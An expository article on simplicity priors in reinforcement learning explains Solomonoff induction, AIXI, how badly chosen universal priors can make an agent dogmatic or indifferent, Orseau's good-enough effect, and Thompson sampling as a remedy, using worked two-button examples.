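# Simplicity priors and behaviour-based criteria for choosing among programs that fit the same interactive history

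## What does it mean for several programs to fit the same history, and why prefer the shortest?

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The field began around 1960 with Ray Solomonoff, who wanted a theory of induction, meaning a rule for predicting future observations from past ones. Any finite record of observations agrees with infinitely many explanations, so the record alone is not enough to identify the right one. Solomonoff proposed writing every explanation as a program, keeping all the programs that agree with the record, and giving the shorter ones more weight. Such a weighting, chosen before any data arrive, is called a simplicity prior.

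The proposal works extremely well for a predictor that only watches, but much less well for an agent, a system that acts on its surroundings and sees only the results of its own actions. Some researchers have tried to repair the prior for agents. Others want a different criterion, among them Michael Timothy Bennett, who ignores length and chooses the policy that constrains behaviour least. The dispute depends on exactly what an agent's data are, when a program fits them, and what the theory guarantees to those who prefer short programs.

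### The interaction loop

In the usual model, an agent chooses an action at each time step and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls the sequence of actions and percepts so far the history, and defines a policy as a function that takes any history and returns the next action. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

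An environment program takes the agent's actions as input, one at a time, and outputs a percept after each. Each percept may depend on all the actions so far, but not on future ones. Such a program is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent, because it determines which percepts would follow any sequence of actions.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the loop with a guessing game. Someone tosses two fifty-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will show heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best policy is to guess 1 every time, but a player who sees suspiciously many heads should switch to 2. The player can discover this without guessing 2, because the coins are visible whatever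 the guess was, but many environments don't reveal what an untried action would have earned.

### Fitting a history

An environment program fits a history if, given the actions the agent took, it outputs the percepts the agent received. Formally, a program p fits a history of n steps if U(p, a₁…aₙ) begins with e₁…eₙ, where U is the machine that runs the programs, the a's are the actions, and the e's are the percepts. What the program would have output for other actions doesn't affect whether it fits. Probabilistic hypotheses can fit to different degrees, and each new percept multiplies a hypothesis's weight by that percept's probability under the hypothesis.

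More programs fit the same history than one might expect. Legg and Hutter give the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, a typical item from an intelligence test. The rule 2k gives 10 as the fifth number. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. Such rules are easy to construct. This polynomial is 2k plus 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), a term that is zero at the first four places, and changing the 2 in front of the brackets to any other number gives another rule with a different fifth value.

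Now let the system act. An agent faces two buttons. It has pressed the left one ten times and received a reward of 0.6 each time, and it has never touched the right one. Consider three environment programs:

- *Zero*: the left button pays 0.6 and the right button pays 0.
- *Same*: either button pays 0.6.
- *One*: the left button pays 0.6 and the right button pays 1.

Given ten left presses, each program outputs 0.6 ten times, so each fits the history perfectly. But the best action depends on which program is true. The agent should stay on the left if *Zero* is true and move to the right if *One* is true. If *Same* is true, the choice makes no difference.

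In the number sequence, the fifth number refutes the rule 2k, the polynomial, or both. An agent that keeps pressing left, however, can receive 0.6 another thousand times and know no more about the right button than it did at the start. Its data can still refute some programs. For example, if a program in which the left button gives 0.6 ten times and then nothing is false, the eleventh press will refute it. But no number of left presses can distinguish *Zero*, *Same* and *One*.

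### Measuring simplicity

When several programs fit the same history, choosing among them requires a criterion other than fit. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, while William of Ockham is remembered for the opposite advice, to discard all but the simplest. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present Solomonoff's theory as a way to follow both, by keeping every theory that fits and ranking them by simplicity.

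The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. A universal Turing machine can run any program, and choosing one is in effect choosing a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. For a typical random string, no program does much better than one that contains the whole string and prints it. Most strings are like this, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2ⁿ strings of length n can be shortened by more than ten bits.

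The same measure applies to environments, where complexity is the length of the shortest description of the program that generates the percepts. This complexity is distinct from the difficulty of doing well in the environment. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment where actions and observations are related in many complicated ways but every action earns full reward. Its complexity is high, yet any policy is optimal. They apply Ockham's razor to the hypothesis about the world, regardless of how simple the resulting behaviour is.

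Preferring the simplest program can lead to a wrong prediction in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty ten-dollar notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note after each yes and keeping it after each no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but unknown to the player, a yes in that round gets him shot. A program that includes this exception fits the first twelve rounds as well as the simpler program without it. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because they judge a choice by what the player could reasonably expect.

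### From lengths to weights

Solomonoff gave a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the probability of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The weights add up to at most 1 if no complete program is the beginning of another.

To apply the rule to the two buttons, suppose that *Same* takes 10 bits, since it can ignore its input, while *Zero* and *One* take 15 bits each because they must check which button the agent pressed. The weights are then 32 to 1 to 1. The expected reward of a right press is (32 × 0.6 + 0 + 1)/34, or about 0.594, while a left press gives a certain 0.6. An agent that looks only one press ahead therefore keeps pressing left. If the language expressed *One* in 14 bits instead of 15, the expected reward of a right press would rise to about 0.606 and the same agent would press right, so the decision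 can depend on the choice of language.

Part of the reason to give longer programs less weight is that the weights must have a finite sum. There are infinitely many programs, so equal positive weights would add up to infinity. If the sum is finite, only finitely many programs can have a weight above any given positive threshold, so every program beyond some length falls below it. This argument doesn't determine how fast the weights decline or how to rank the short programs.

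Rathmanner and Hutter give a more ambitious argument. If we treat every 20-bit string as an equally likely program, a 10-bit program accounts for 1,024 of the strings, because it behaves the same whatever ten bits follow it, while a 15-bit program accounts for only 32. Treating long strings as equally likely therefore favours short programs, in exactly the ratio that the halving rule gives. Rathmanner and Hutter count this as a fundamental justification of Ockham's razor. But the argument assumes that the strings of one particular language are equally likely, and someone who doubts that the language is fair has no reason to accept that assumption.

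Adding up the weights gives Solomonoff's mixture:

M(x) = the sum of 2⁻ˡᵉⁿᵍᵗʰ⁽ᵖ⁾ over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" here means that the program stops producing x if one removes bits from its end, which prevents the sum from counting padded copies. The probability that the symbol b comes next after x is M(xb)/M(x), the share of the weight of all fitting programs that belongs to those that continue with b. Every fitting program contributes to the prediction, but the shortest has by far the largest single weight, and Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that M(x) is roughly 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾. For an agent, the sum is the same except that the programs receive the agent's actions as input. AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined by combining Solomonoff's prediction with the maximisation of expected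 reward, uses this interactive mixture.

### The error bound

The main reason to take the mixture seriously is a theorem that limits its total prediction error. Suppose a program of k bits generates the sequence deterministically. At each step, the mixture gives some probability p to the symbol that actually comes next, and its error is 1 − p. Summed over the whole infinite sequence, these errors come to at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k. The latest statement of the result, in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026), adds a constant to this bound that does not depend on the sequence.

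The bound can be proved by tracking the total weight of the remaining programs, which is at most 1 at the start. When a symbol arrives, every program that output something else drops out for good, and the remaining weight is the old weight multiplied by p. The true program never drops out, so the total never falls below its weight, 2⁻ᵏ. Hence the product of all the p's is at least 2⁻ᵏ. Taking logarithms, the sum of ln(1/p) over all steps is at most k ln 2. The error at each step, 1 − p, is at most ln(1/p), so the sum of the errors is also at most k ln 2.

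Wrong programs lose weight with each wrong forecast, and the weight they can lose is limited. A forecast counts as a mistake if it gave the true symbol a probability of one half or less. Each mistake at least halves the total weight, which can halve at most k times, so there are at most k mistakes. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, there are at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

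The theorem does not assume that the world is simple. Its proof needs only that the mixture dominates each hypothesis, meaning that it always assigns a string at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the hypothesis assigns to it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a mixture over any countable set of hypotheses has this property if each hypothesis has positive weight. If the true hypothesis has weight w, the bound is ln(1/w), whatever the prior. Preferring short programs makes this bound small when the true program is short. Rathmanner and Hutter add that any other reasonable prior gives bounds that are about the same or weaker.

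Versions of this result also cover sequences that involve chance. Bauwens and Kuznetsov restate Solomonoff's 1978 result that, if a k-bit program computes the true probabilities, the expected sum of the squared differences between those probabilities and the mixture's is at most k ln √2 plus a constant. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that if a predictor that knows the true distribution makes finitely many errors, so does Solomonoff's.

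The theorem limits the total prediction error but not when the errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a sequence that repeats one image, where the image has a complexity of about a million bits. The bound on total error is then also of the order of a million, but nearly all of that error can only fall within the first showing of the image. After that, a very short program ("copy what you have just seen") predicts the rest, and the bound on the remaining errors drops to a small constant. Errors can also come late. After a long run of ones, the mixture gives a somewhat higher probability to a zero when the run has reached 1,000,000 than when it has reached 982,093, because "ones until step one million, then a zero" is a shorter program than the same program with the less regular number. Both probabilities are tiny, and the theorem limits the total error that all such moments can contribute.

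A more serious limitation arises when a sequence is only partly predictable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider cases where a computable pattern fixes some of the bits and leaves the others arbitrary, as when every second bit repeats the one before it. The errors on the fixed bits tend to zero and the sum of their squares stays bounded, but for some patterns the sum of the errors themselves can grow without limit, though very slowly. This matters for agents because a history interleaves percepts with actions, and an environment program determines only the percepts. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also mention a solution, which is to give the programs the arbitrary part as input instead of predicting it. In their classification problem, this makes the summed error bounded again. The interactive mixture treats actions the same way.

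### How much does the language matter?

All the lengths so far depend on the reference machine, and in principle the choice of machine can change them by any amount. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that any string, however irregular, has complexity 1 on some universal machine, because the string can be built into the machine.

The invariance theorem limits the damage. Take two universal machines, U and V. Because V is universal, there is a program for V that interprets programs written for U. Let c be its length. To describe x on V one can always supply the interpreter followed by the shortest description of x on U, and so

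K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

The same reasoning works in the other direction with another interpreter. The constant c depends on the two machines and is the same for every x, so changing machines raises the bound on summed error by at most c ln 2, however long the history is.

Suppose a sequence consists only of ones and a sensible language describes it in 20 bits. The errors then sum to less than 14. In a poorly suited language that needs a 1,000-bit interpreter for the same description, the bound rises to about 707, which is about fifty times higher. Over a million observations, however, this still limits the average error to less than 0.1%, and over a billion the difference between the two languages hardly matters.

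Suppose every observation is a one, and the perverse language gives the true hypothesis, "all ones", a length of 1,020 bits and a rival, "a fair coin", a length of 20 bits. The coin hypothesis starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of "all ones", a factor about three hundred digits long. Each observed one halves the coin's weight and leaves the weight of "all ones" unchanged, so the two are equal after 1,000 observations. "All ones" outweighs the coin by about a thousand to one after 1,010 observations and by about a million to one after 1,020. A rival that gave a one probability 0.9 at every step would keep the same initial advantage for about 6,600 observations, though its forecasts would be much closer to the truth in the meantime. In passive prediction, 1,000 bits of bias in the language raise the bound on summed error by about 693, however quickly the rivals lose their advantage.

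The delay may last for the whole of a short sequence. Leike and Hutter remark that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m errors in the first m steps. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that there is no rigorous definition of a "natural" machine, one without hidden biases. They suggest that natural machines should have short interpreters for one another, but admit that this needs an agreed machine to start from, which nobody has. In practice, they advise putting everything already known in front of the new data, so that the sequence is never short. This is sensible, but it works only because the extra data reduce the bias in the way just described, so it does not help where more data of the same kind would not.

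### Minimum description length

No one can run Solomonoff's predictor, because neither K nor M is computable. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) concludes from this that any computable predictor must make infinitely many errors on some sequences. The standard construction runs the predictor and makes each next bit the opposite of its guess. If the predictor is computable, then so is the sequence, and the predictor is wrong at every step.

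The best-known practical relative is the minimum description length principle. It replaces the class of all programs with a manageable family of statistical models, each with a method for compressing data, and selects the model that compresses the data best. The older, closely related method of minimum message length minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data after the model has compressed them. For example, 1,000 coin tosses, of which 900 came up heads, take 1,000 bits uncompressed. A model that states the proportion of heads takes about 10 bits and compresses the tosses to about 469, for a total of 479. A more elaborate model, such as one with a separate proportion for each hour of the day, is worth adopting only if it saves more bits on the data than it needs to be stated. These methods usually settle on one model, whereas Solomonoff induction keeps them all, and their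 guarantees apply only to the family of models they start from.

### Where the data come from

The proof of the error bound relies on the data arriving whatever the predictor believes, which is easy to overlook because prediction normally works this way. If a forecaster wrongly expects sunshine, it still rains, and the programs that output sunshine lose weight. A player in the coin game who guesses badly still sees how the coins fell. Because the data keep arriving, they eventually contradict the false programs, which then lose weight.

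The proof's arithmetic also holds for agents when their actions are supplied as inputs, and Leike and Hutter report that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own actions with a small total number of errors. But this covers only the actions it takes. At the two buttons, *Zero*, *Same* and *One* give identical forecasts for every left press. As long as the agent presses left, it makes no mistakes, so none of the three programs loses weight to the others. The agent will get evidence about the right button only if its current beliefs make that button worth pressing.

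## Why can the shortest-program rule fail when an agent's actions shape its data?

The agent with two buttons kept pressing left partly because it planned only one press ahead. A better planner would also consider what it might learn from each press, as AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, does. If a simplicity prior is enough for good action in any agent, it should be enough in AIXI.

### How AIXI chooses an action

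Write ξ for the interactive mixture of environment programs. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected future reward under ξ.

For an agent with a fixed number of steps to live, the expected reward of taking action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = the sum over percepts e of ξ(e | h, a) × [r + the largest Q(hae, a′) over next actions a′],

where r is the reward in e, and Q is zero after the last step. An agent without a fixed lifetime gives later rewards less weight, so that the total stays finite. The maximum inside the brackets depends on e, so the plan can change with what the agent sees. Because of this, information has a value for AIXI even though nobody pays it for being curious.

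In the two-button example, a single right press was worth 0.594 and a left press 0.6. With two presses left, AIXI can try the right button and then press whichever button is better. The second press is then worth 0.612 on average, so the two presses total about 1.206, compared with 1.2 for pressing left twice. AIXI therefore presses right first, although it expects slightly less from that press than from a left press.

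How much an agent gains from exploring depends on how long it has. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the explorer has a total of 36 and the other agent has about 90. After 1,000 steps, the explorer has 936 and the other agent has about 900.

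AIXI settles this trade-off by maximizing expected reward under its prior. It explores when it expects the results to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment. Its claim to be optimal also depends on the prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent earns more reward on average when environments are weighted by the universal prior, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment.

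### When trying something new looks too dangerous

A fourth program for the two buttons, *Trap*, also fits the history of ten left presses. In *Trap*, the left button gives 0.6 until the agent first presses right, after which both buttons give 0 forever.

Suppose the language expresses *Trap* in 16 bits, one more than *Zero* or *One*. An agent that tries the right button and then acts optimally can expect about 0.603 per press in the long run. This is more than the 0.6 it already gets, so it will try the button if it has at least seven presses left. If the language instead expresses *Trap* in 15 bits, the long-run figure drops to about 0.594. Shortening this one program by one bit therefore keeps the agent from ever pressing right, however many presses it has left. Its left presses don't alter that decision, because they never change the programs' relative weights.

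Leike and Hutter cite a theorem by Hutter showing that while AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. But to know whether the policy is good, the agent would also need to know the value of the policies it doesn't follow.

### The dogmatic prior

*Trap* keeps an agent in one habit in one small world. Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable universal prior can do the same for almost any habit. They call it the dogmatic prior because the agent conforms to an arbitrary ideology, expecting punishment if it deviates.

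Their construction starts with any computable policy π and the ordinary mixture ξ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected future reward, scaled so that 1 means full reward forever and 0 means none. They then define a punishing environment, ν, which produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them as long as the agent follows π. From the first deviation onwards, the reward in ν is always 0.

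The new prior gives ν a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. It is still a universal prior because every environment program keeps a positive weight inside ξ. With ε = 0.1, the ratio of the weights is ten to one, so the agent initially assigns a probability of about 0.91 to the punishing environment and about 0.09 to the ordinary mixture.

As long as the agent obeys π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor at every step, and the belief in ν stays at 0.91 however many steps the agent takes.

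If the agent deviates, it gets no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so deviating is worth at most 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1, or about 0.09. If it obeys, the predictions under ν and ξ are the same, so obeying is worth the value of π under ξ. The theorem covers every history where this value is above ε, here 0.1. Since 0.1 is more than 0.09, obeying is the only optimal action, and the same comparison applies at the next step.

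If π is "always press left", the agent earns 0.6 per press. If the right button gives 1, the agent loses 0.4 on every press for the rest of its lifetime. A single right press would end this, because any positive reward after a deviation is impossible under ν. The reward would reduce ν's weight to zero and leave the ordinary mixture. But AIXI will not press right while it expects enough reward from the left button.

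AIXI may stop following π if it expects almost no reward from continuing, because it then has little to lose. The smaller ε is, the lower that expected reward must fall before AIXI might deviate. With ε = 0.001, AIXI follows π as long as it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward from doing so.

A dogmatic agent can fail in this way even though it learns well. The environment ν contains a copy of ξ, so the agent learns from its percepts as well as ordinary AIXI would if it followed the same policy. It could learn to predict very accurately everything it sees while obeying.

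Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to tasks that AIXI ought to find easy. In one, the agent predicts the bits of a sequence and earns 1 for each correct guess. If π is a policy that gets every third bit right, dogmatic AIXI follows it and earns a third of the possible reward, while guessing at random would earn half. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with different payouts, and dogmatic AIXI can stay forever on any machine with a positive expected payout. In more complicated worlds, it can stay forever in any loop that gives some reward.

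In the prediction task, however, AIXI does succeed under any prior if it cares only about its next reward. Once it has learned that π is about to guess wrong, it expects almost no reward from obeying π at that step, and the threat of losing all later rewards doesn't deter it because it ignores them. The harm from the dogmatic prior in this task therefore depends on the agent caring about later rewards.

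The original proof treats the mixture ξ as an environment, so the agent's hypotheses must include it. Leike's thesis removes this requirement by pairing each environment with a copy that behaves identically until the agent disobeys, then punishes it. With ε = 0.1, the copies have a total weight of 0.9 and the originals 0.1. The threat therefore also works for narrower classes of hypotheses, provided they contain these copies. It doesn't work where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. For example, permanent punishment is impossible in a class of worlds where every state is reachable from every other.

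*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with a software demonstration of agents of this kind, includes a small simulation of the effect. The agent starts in the corner of a grid that has no traps, but its prior assigns a high probability, but not certainty, to the neighbouring squares being traps. The agent stays in its corner for the whole run and collects no positive reward. The prior covers a small set of possible grids, and its designer chose it to produce the failure, so the run demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how common it is.

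Another experiment in *AIXIjs* has the opposite outcome. An agent whose model allows for several reward dispensers sometimes finds the dispenser early, then leaves it to look for others, and its average reward falls for a while. Both agents maximise expected reward, but their models differ in what the unvisited squares may contain.

### The indifference prior

The dogmatic prior makes one policy look better than all the others. Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which all policies look equally good. It applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, and for simplicity we can suppose that the agent has two actions, 0 and 1.

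They build an altered reference machine, U′, from an ordinary machine U. Every program for U′ consists of a string s of m bits followed by an ordinary program p. The machine runs p but alters the agent's actions on the way in:

U′(sp, a₁…aₜ) = U(p, a₁…aₜ xor s₁…sₜ).

Here "xor" swaps the action at step k if the kth bit of s is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0. All the strings s have the same length, so they receive equal weight, and each bit of s is a fair coin toss under the mixture.

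For example, p could be *One*, in which the left button gives a reward of 0.6 and the right button gives 1. The buttons work as labelled if the first bit of s is 0 and are swapped if it is 1. Before the first press, each button is therefore equally likely to give 0.6 or 1, so its expected reward is 0.8. The same averaging works for every other program p, including those in which actions have long-term consequences.

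Experience does not break the tie either. If the agent presses left and receives 1, it may conclude that the buttons changed places on that press. But each step has its own bit, and the first bit carries no information about the second, so the two buttons are again equally good on the next press. The same is true for all m steps. Since the agent gives no weight to what happens afterwards, every policy is optimal, and AIXI's actions depend on how it breaks ties.

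Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits. For a lifetime of a million steps, even the simplest program takes more than a million bits. The theorem no longer holds if the agent lives longer than m steps and the machine stays the same.

The dogmatic prior needs much less distortion. Running an ordinary program on the indifferent machine takes m extra bits, a bias as long as the agent's whole life. Leike and Hutter put the overhead on the dogmatic machine at about log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, so four bits are enough for ε = 0.1. A four-bit handicap raises the bound on summed error in passive prediction by less than 3, but it can permanently fix an agent's behaviour.

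### Measures of intelligence that depend on the machine

Hutter proved several optimality results for AIXI, and one might hope that they exclude such behaviour. The best known concerns a measure of intelligence that he and Shane Legg proposed. Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula takes the value that a policy achieves in each environment, multiplies it by the environment's weight, and adds up the results:

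Υ(π) = the sum over environments ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν).

This equals the value of π in the mixture ξ. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest value in ξ, so it has the highest possible score. The result is correct, but it depends on scoring AIXI with its own prior. If the measure and the agent use different reference machines, AIXI is no longer guaranteed the highest score.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, which is optimal under its own universal prior, can score close to the minimum under another. For AIXI on any universal machine, there is an environment where the agent's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. A new universal prior can give this environment a weight of 0.99 and the original mixture a weight of 0.01. Under the new prior, the same agent scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores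 at least 0.99.

One can also keep the measure fixed and change the agent, by using a computable policy with a score close to the lowest possible as the ideology of a dogmatic prior. With a small enough ε, AIXI will follow this policy for any chosen number of steps, and discounting ensures that the remaining steps barely affect its score. This AIXI therefore also scores close to the lowest possible under the original measure. By the same method, every computable policy, including one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score under some universal prior.

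Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property looks more objective than an intelligence score because it doesn't depend on a prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Their proof constructs an environment in which a given policy π does better than a rival. If the rival does better than π in some environment, the two policies must choose different actions after some history. The constructed environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than the rival there, so the rival does not dominate it. This works for any π and any rival, even if π is not computable, because the environment's program only needs to store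 one finite history and one action. Leike later extended the result to policies that choose at random. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that always takes the same action.

### Why there is no invariance theorem for AIXI

For passive prediction, the invariance theorem limits the harm from a poorly chosen programming language to a fixed amount, no matter how much data arrives. Hutter at first expected something similar for AIXI. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes in passing that the agent "(slightly) depends" on the choice of universal machine, and in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he still called AIXI "essentially uniquely defined".

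An invariance theorem for agents would have to limit how much reward AIXI can lose when the machine changes, but the dogmatic prior rules out any fixed limit. In the two-button example, four bits of bias can make the agent lose 0.4 in reward on every press. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

Changing the language still adds only a constant to the bound on errors in predicting the results of the actions the agent actually takes. But the agent may act differently under the two languages and so get different data.

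Leike's thesis adds a case where every program has the same output and length on two machines, yet an agent fails on one of them. The agent is AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, that a candidate program never overstates the value of its own plan. Among the programs that pass, it follows the one that claims the highest value. Leike alters the reference machine so that, before running anything, it spends some time looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. If the machine finds one, it outputs an impossibly high value.

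If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the altered machine behaves exactly like the original. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can never approve any program if it relies on proofs in that theory. Leike calls this the Gödel prior. The problem is specific to AIXItl's method of checking programs, because AIXI doesn't depend on such proofs.

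### Good enough

All these constructions begin with a badly chosen prior, but Laurent Orseau had already proved in 2010 that AIXI can fail under any fixed prior. His standard was asymptotic optimality, which requires the value of the agent's policy to eventually approach the value of the best policy in every computable environment. AIXI doesn't meet this standard, even though an agent that performs poorly early on can still meet it.

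Leike restates the proof with an environment that has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 each time. The other sends the agent down a corridor that gives no reward and then leads back to the start. The corridor gets longer over time, so an agent that enters it at step t has a value of at most 1/t.

Suppose this environment is the true one, and AIXI's prior gives it a weight of 0.01. That weight never falls, because the environment predicts every percept correctly. AIXI therefore always expects at least 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, from its best available plan. If AIXI kept returning to the corridor forever, the value it expects would have to converge to the true value, which is at most 1/t whenever it enters. Its estimate would eventually fall below 0.005, contradicting that minimum. So AIXI must eventually stop visiting the corridor and take the safe action forever.

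A second environment can be identical until some time after that last visit, when the abandoned action starts giving a reward of 1. AIXI has the same history in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second, it keeps collecting 0.5 per step while the best policy collects 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent stops testing other actions when it expects the tests to lose more reward than they gain.

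Any positive weight, not just 0.01, gives the same contradiction at some later time, so no choice of reference machine avoids the result. Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but Leike thinks this claim is now in serious doubt.

It is less clear that AIXI ought to behave differently. It expects to lose more reward than it gains from another trip down the corridor, and an agent that never stopped checking would keep losing reward in worlds where nothing changes. Leike points out that asymptotic optimality also requires the agent to try out traps, in case they contain something valuable. Orseau's theorem proves that maximising expected reward and eventually doing as well as possible everywhere are different aims, but not that the second is better.

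### Bad language or too little exploration?

The shortest-program rule can fail for two reasons. Program length depends on the programming language, so an arbitrary choice of language changes which actions look best. The agent may also explore too little and stop collecting evidence that could correct its beliefs.

The indifference prior fails solely because of the choice of reference machine. The agent could try every action as often as it liked and still learn nothing useful about the next step, because each step has its own random bit. Orseau's theorem is solely about exploration, since it holds for every reference machine, even a perfectly chosen one.

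The dogmatic prior depends on both the language, which gives the agent its initial belief in punishment, and a lack of exploration, which leaves that belief untested. According to Leike and Hutter, this pattern is usual. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and relies on its prior, so the prior's bias persists. A better language would remove this particular threat. Forced exploration would show that the threat is false, but it would be risky if the threat were real.

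The results about intelligence scores show that the scores depend on the language. The Pareto result, which concerns neither cause, shows that every policy passes one test of quality. This is a reason to discard the test, but it is not evidence that AIXI acts badly.

### Do ordinary languages behave this badly?

The theorems on bad priors prove that certain universal machines exist, but not that AIXI would go wrong on a machine based on, say, a standard programming language. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind the dogmatic and indifference priors unnatural. They claim that, without further assumptions about the machine, nobody can guarantee that AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem or every prediction task.

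In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant grants that there is a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors, but another asks what makes a prior good if being universal is not enough. That question has no agreed answer, so it is hard to say how reassuring the word "unnatural" should be.

An ordinary language might cause less trouble, because a program that punishes the agent forever for pressing the right button has a counterpart that rewards it forever for the same press. The two differ only in whether the final loop outputs 0 or 1, so their lengths should be similar. The dogmatic prior, by contrast, gives the punishing program a huge weight without giving the rewarding one a comparable weight. Legg and Joel Veness have proposed choosing a "symmetric" universal prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half.

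*Treasure* adds such a promise to the two buttons by making both give 1 forever after one right press. With *Trap* alone at 15 bits, the agent never pressed right. With *Trap* and *Treasure* both at 15 bits, trying the right button is worth about 0.606 per press in the long run, and an agent with at least four presses left will try it.

But symmetry does not always produce exploration. If the language expressed both programs in 13 bits, they would dominate the calculation, and the long-run figure would fall to about 0.590. Together, the threat and the promise are an even gamble between 0 and 1, with an expected value of 0.5, so an agent that already gets 0.6 has no reason to take it. It would take the gamble if the left button gave only 0.4. So even without a rigged language, whether AIXI ever tests its beliefs can depend on a few bits of program length and on how much reward it already gets.

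## Can the simplicity prior be repaired for interactive agents?

AIXI can stay with the left button forever because pressing left gives it no evidence about the right one. Some researchers have tried to fix this by making the agent explore more than its expected reward would justify. Others have tried to rule out suspicious programming languages, or to have the agent predict its own actions as part of the world.

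### Acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis

The exploration method with the clearest guarantee is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and originally dealt with choosing among slot machines. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended it to any countable class of environments, including all computable ones. The agent starts with the same weighted collection of programs as AIXI, but instead of averaging over them it repeats three steps:

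1. Draw one environment program at random, with a probability equal to its current weight.
2. Follow the best policy for that program for a while.
3. Update the weights of all programs on the new percepts, and draw again.

"A while" means one effective horizon, the number of steps that covers all but a small fraction of the future rewards the agent cares about. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, the first 22 steps cover about 90% of the total weight. The agent ignores a smaller fraction as time passes.

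The dogmatic prior for the policy "always press left" gives a weight of 0.91 to the environment that punishes any deviation and 0.09 to the ordinary programs. If the ordinary programs are *Same*, *Zero* and *One* in the ratio 32 to 1 to 1, *One* has a weight of about 0.0027. In this example, *One* is true, so pressing the right button gives a reward of 1, and the agent presses left whenever the drawn program makes the buttons equally good.

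AIXI averages over all the programs and never presses right. The sampling agent draws *One* about once in 374 draws. Until then it presses left, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the chance of drawing *One* stays the same and the agent will almost surely draw it eventually. With 22 presses per draw, this takes about 8,200 presses on average. The agent then presses right and receives 1. This rules out the punishing environment and *Zero*, which both predicted 0, and *Same*, which predicted 0.6, so the agent presses right from then on.

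Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. For every environment in the class,

E[V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ)] → 0 as t → ∞,

where hₜ is the history at step t, V* is the value of the best policy from there, and V(π, hₜ) is the value of the agent's own policy. The expectation E covers both the agent's random draws and any chance in the environment. Equivalently, for any margin, the probability that the agent falls short of the best policy by more than that margin tends to zero. The theorem requires only that the true environment has a positive weight, so it holds for every reference machine.

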